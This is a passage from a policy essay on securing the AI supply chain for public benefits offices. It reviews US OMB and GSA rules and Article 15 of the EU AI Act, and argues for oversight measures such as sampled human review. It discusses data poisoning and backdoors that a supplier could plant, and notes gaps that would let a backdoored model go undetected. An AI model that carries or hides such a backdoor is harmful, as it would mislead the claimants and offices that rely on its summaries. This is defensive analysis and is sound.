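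In January 2026, however, OMB loosened its rules on software security. Memorandum M-26-05 ended the requirement that agencies obtain a signed statement from each software producer that it followed secure development practices. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) explains that each agency may now decide whether to ask for these statements and for lists of software components. Agencies must still keep complete inventories of their hardware and software, and agency heads remain responsible for the security of both.

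Another OMB memorandum, M-25-21 of April 2025, sets risk rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Agencies have to test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, keep it under human oversight and offer a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

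Much depends on which systems count. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring policy, advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs extra scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A US version of the invented benefits office could reason the same way and argue that its model only summarises, while a caseworker decides. Yet a caseworker who reads nothing but the summary has in effect let the model choose the evidence. (Benefits are a different field from hiring, so this is an inference about how the argument might spread.)

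GSA, which runs the OneGov purchasing scheme, has proposed its own contract clause. The first draft, in March 2026, was titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that by June GSA had narrowed the title to the safeguarding of data within large language models. The June draft would apply to contractors who process government data through such models, and Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) lists its subjects as data protection, intellectual property and ethical development. Protecting claimants' data is valuable, but a model that leaks none of it can still write false summaries.

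The final clause took effect on 19 October with some changes that industry groups had asked for, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

A separate presidential directive, issued in June, tells national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to protect advanced models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). The statutes that the Defense Department used against Anthropic add a power to exclude a risky supplier, but this does not help a department that has not noticed anything wrong.

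### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves suppliers and regulators much room to disagree about when these measures are required.

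The duty falls mainly on the supplier. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim benefits. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, so a supplier might argue that a summariser is exempt. The supplier would find it harder to argue this for the part that flags claims, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

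For most public-sector uses, suppliers assess their own compliance and keep technical documents that national authorities can inspect. Breaking the rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, and authorities can order a system off the market. Each member state decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the first group of high-risk systems, which includes systems used for benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

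### Which entry points the rules cover

The table compares the three OMB memoranda, Article 15 and the agencies' advice for each of the seven entry points. "General" means the rule imposes a broad duty to keep the system secure but does not specifically mention that entry point.

| Entry point | OMB memoranda (binding on US agencies) | Article 15 (binding for high-risk systems from December 2027) | Advice only |
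|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | General | Named | Hashes, filtering, supplier certificates |
| Weights | General | Named, for pre-trained components | Signatures, register of approved versions |
| Model file and settings | Some settings disclosed, to check neutrality | General | Safe file formats, malware scans |
| Software libraries | Inventory required, suppliers' component lists optional | General | Component lists, scans |
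| Updates | General | General | Test each version before approval |
| Documents read in use | General | Named | Input filters, few permissions, human approval |
| Supplier's staff | General | Unclear | Background checks on the supplier, audit rights |

The rules protect least against the case in the last row. Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties", which might include a rogue engineer but is unlikely to include the supplier itself. In the mathematical proof, the supplier plants the backdoor, so a rule that lets suppliers assess themselves would depend on the attacker's honesty.

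The guides advise organisations to prepare for incidents, but they concentrate on containing the attack and restoring the system. They offer little advice on the step that matters to claimants, finding and reopening the decisions an office made while the model was compromised.

### What organisations know about their own systems

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's cyber security centre (GCSCC), reports the results of a survey conducted before a workshop. Of the respondents, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% said theirs had changed suppliers over trust or compliance.

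There were only 18 respondents, from 13 organisations, so these figures appear to mean 14 people and 5 people. They came from banks, technology companies, defence contractors and universities as well as government. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure for visibility could be anywhere between about half and nine in ten. These respondents were attending a workshop on AI supply chains, so they were not a random sample and probably know more about the subject than most buyers. They also described contracts that left it unclear who was responsible for security. Some described staff using AI tools without approval, and a public body cannot put a tool in its inventory if it doesn't know that its staff use it.

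Larger figures are no more reliable. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote in October 2025 that around 25% of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning. The joint edition published five months later changed this to "several organisations". The vaguer wording is better, since most victims of a well-made backdoor would not know they were victims. Both editions also cite joint reporting as confirmation that attackers are already poisoning training data. They seem to be referring to the NSA's sheet, which describes methods that researchers explored and calls them viable threats, but names no incident.

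US agencies must keep complete software inventories. Yet during the removal of Claude, managers at the Department of Health and Human Services had to ask staff what depended on the model, which suggests the department's inventory did not record this.

### The case against heavier duties

OMB dropped the compulsory statements because it considered them "unproven and burdensome" and thought they rewarded compliance over real investment in security. It also thought a single form for every product kept agencies from designing checks to suit their own risks. This criticism has some merit, since a supplier can sign a statement about secure development while an intruder is reading its engineers' access tokens.

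Requirements also cause delay. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months of vetting. A small company might not survive such a wait, which would leave governments with fewer suppliers and more offices dependent on each one. An office also keeps its old system while it waits for a new one. The Medicare portal was outdated when OpenAI's agent got into it, and a rule that slows replacement can prolong known weaknesses.

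These objections are strongest against laws that require documents, and much weaker against laws on how an office uses the model. No general test can establish that a model has no backdoor, so a law that demanded a certificate saying so would mostly produce paperwork. But a law could require an office to limit the model's permissions, record which version produced each output, and have someone read a random sample of files before seeing the model's answer. None of these measures relies on the supplier's honesty. For the benefits office, reading 50 of its 2,000 weekly bundles in full would take 2.5% of the reading it did before it bought the model. The records would also let the office find the affected decisions if it later learned that a version was compromised.

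An office could do all this voluntarily, and OMB's approach assumes that agencies will choose sensible protections. But an office saves money by cutting back on checks, while someone else loses income when a summary is wrong. The same argument supports a compulsory minimum of security spending. Agencies also vary in skill. A large department can design its own checks, but a small one may have nobody who knows what to ask for and would benefit most from a standard list.

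OMB's neutrality rule offers a partial answer to the worry about old systems, because it applies to existing contracts when an agency wants to extend them. A security requirement could work the same way, so that agencies couldn't avoid the checks by keeping an old system. Some offices would still find the checks too expensive for the time the model saves. Where a decision can take away someone's home, that would be a good reason for staff to go back to reading the files themselves.
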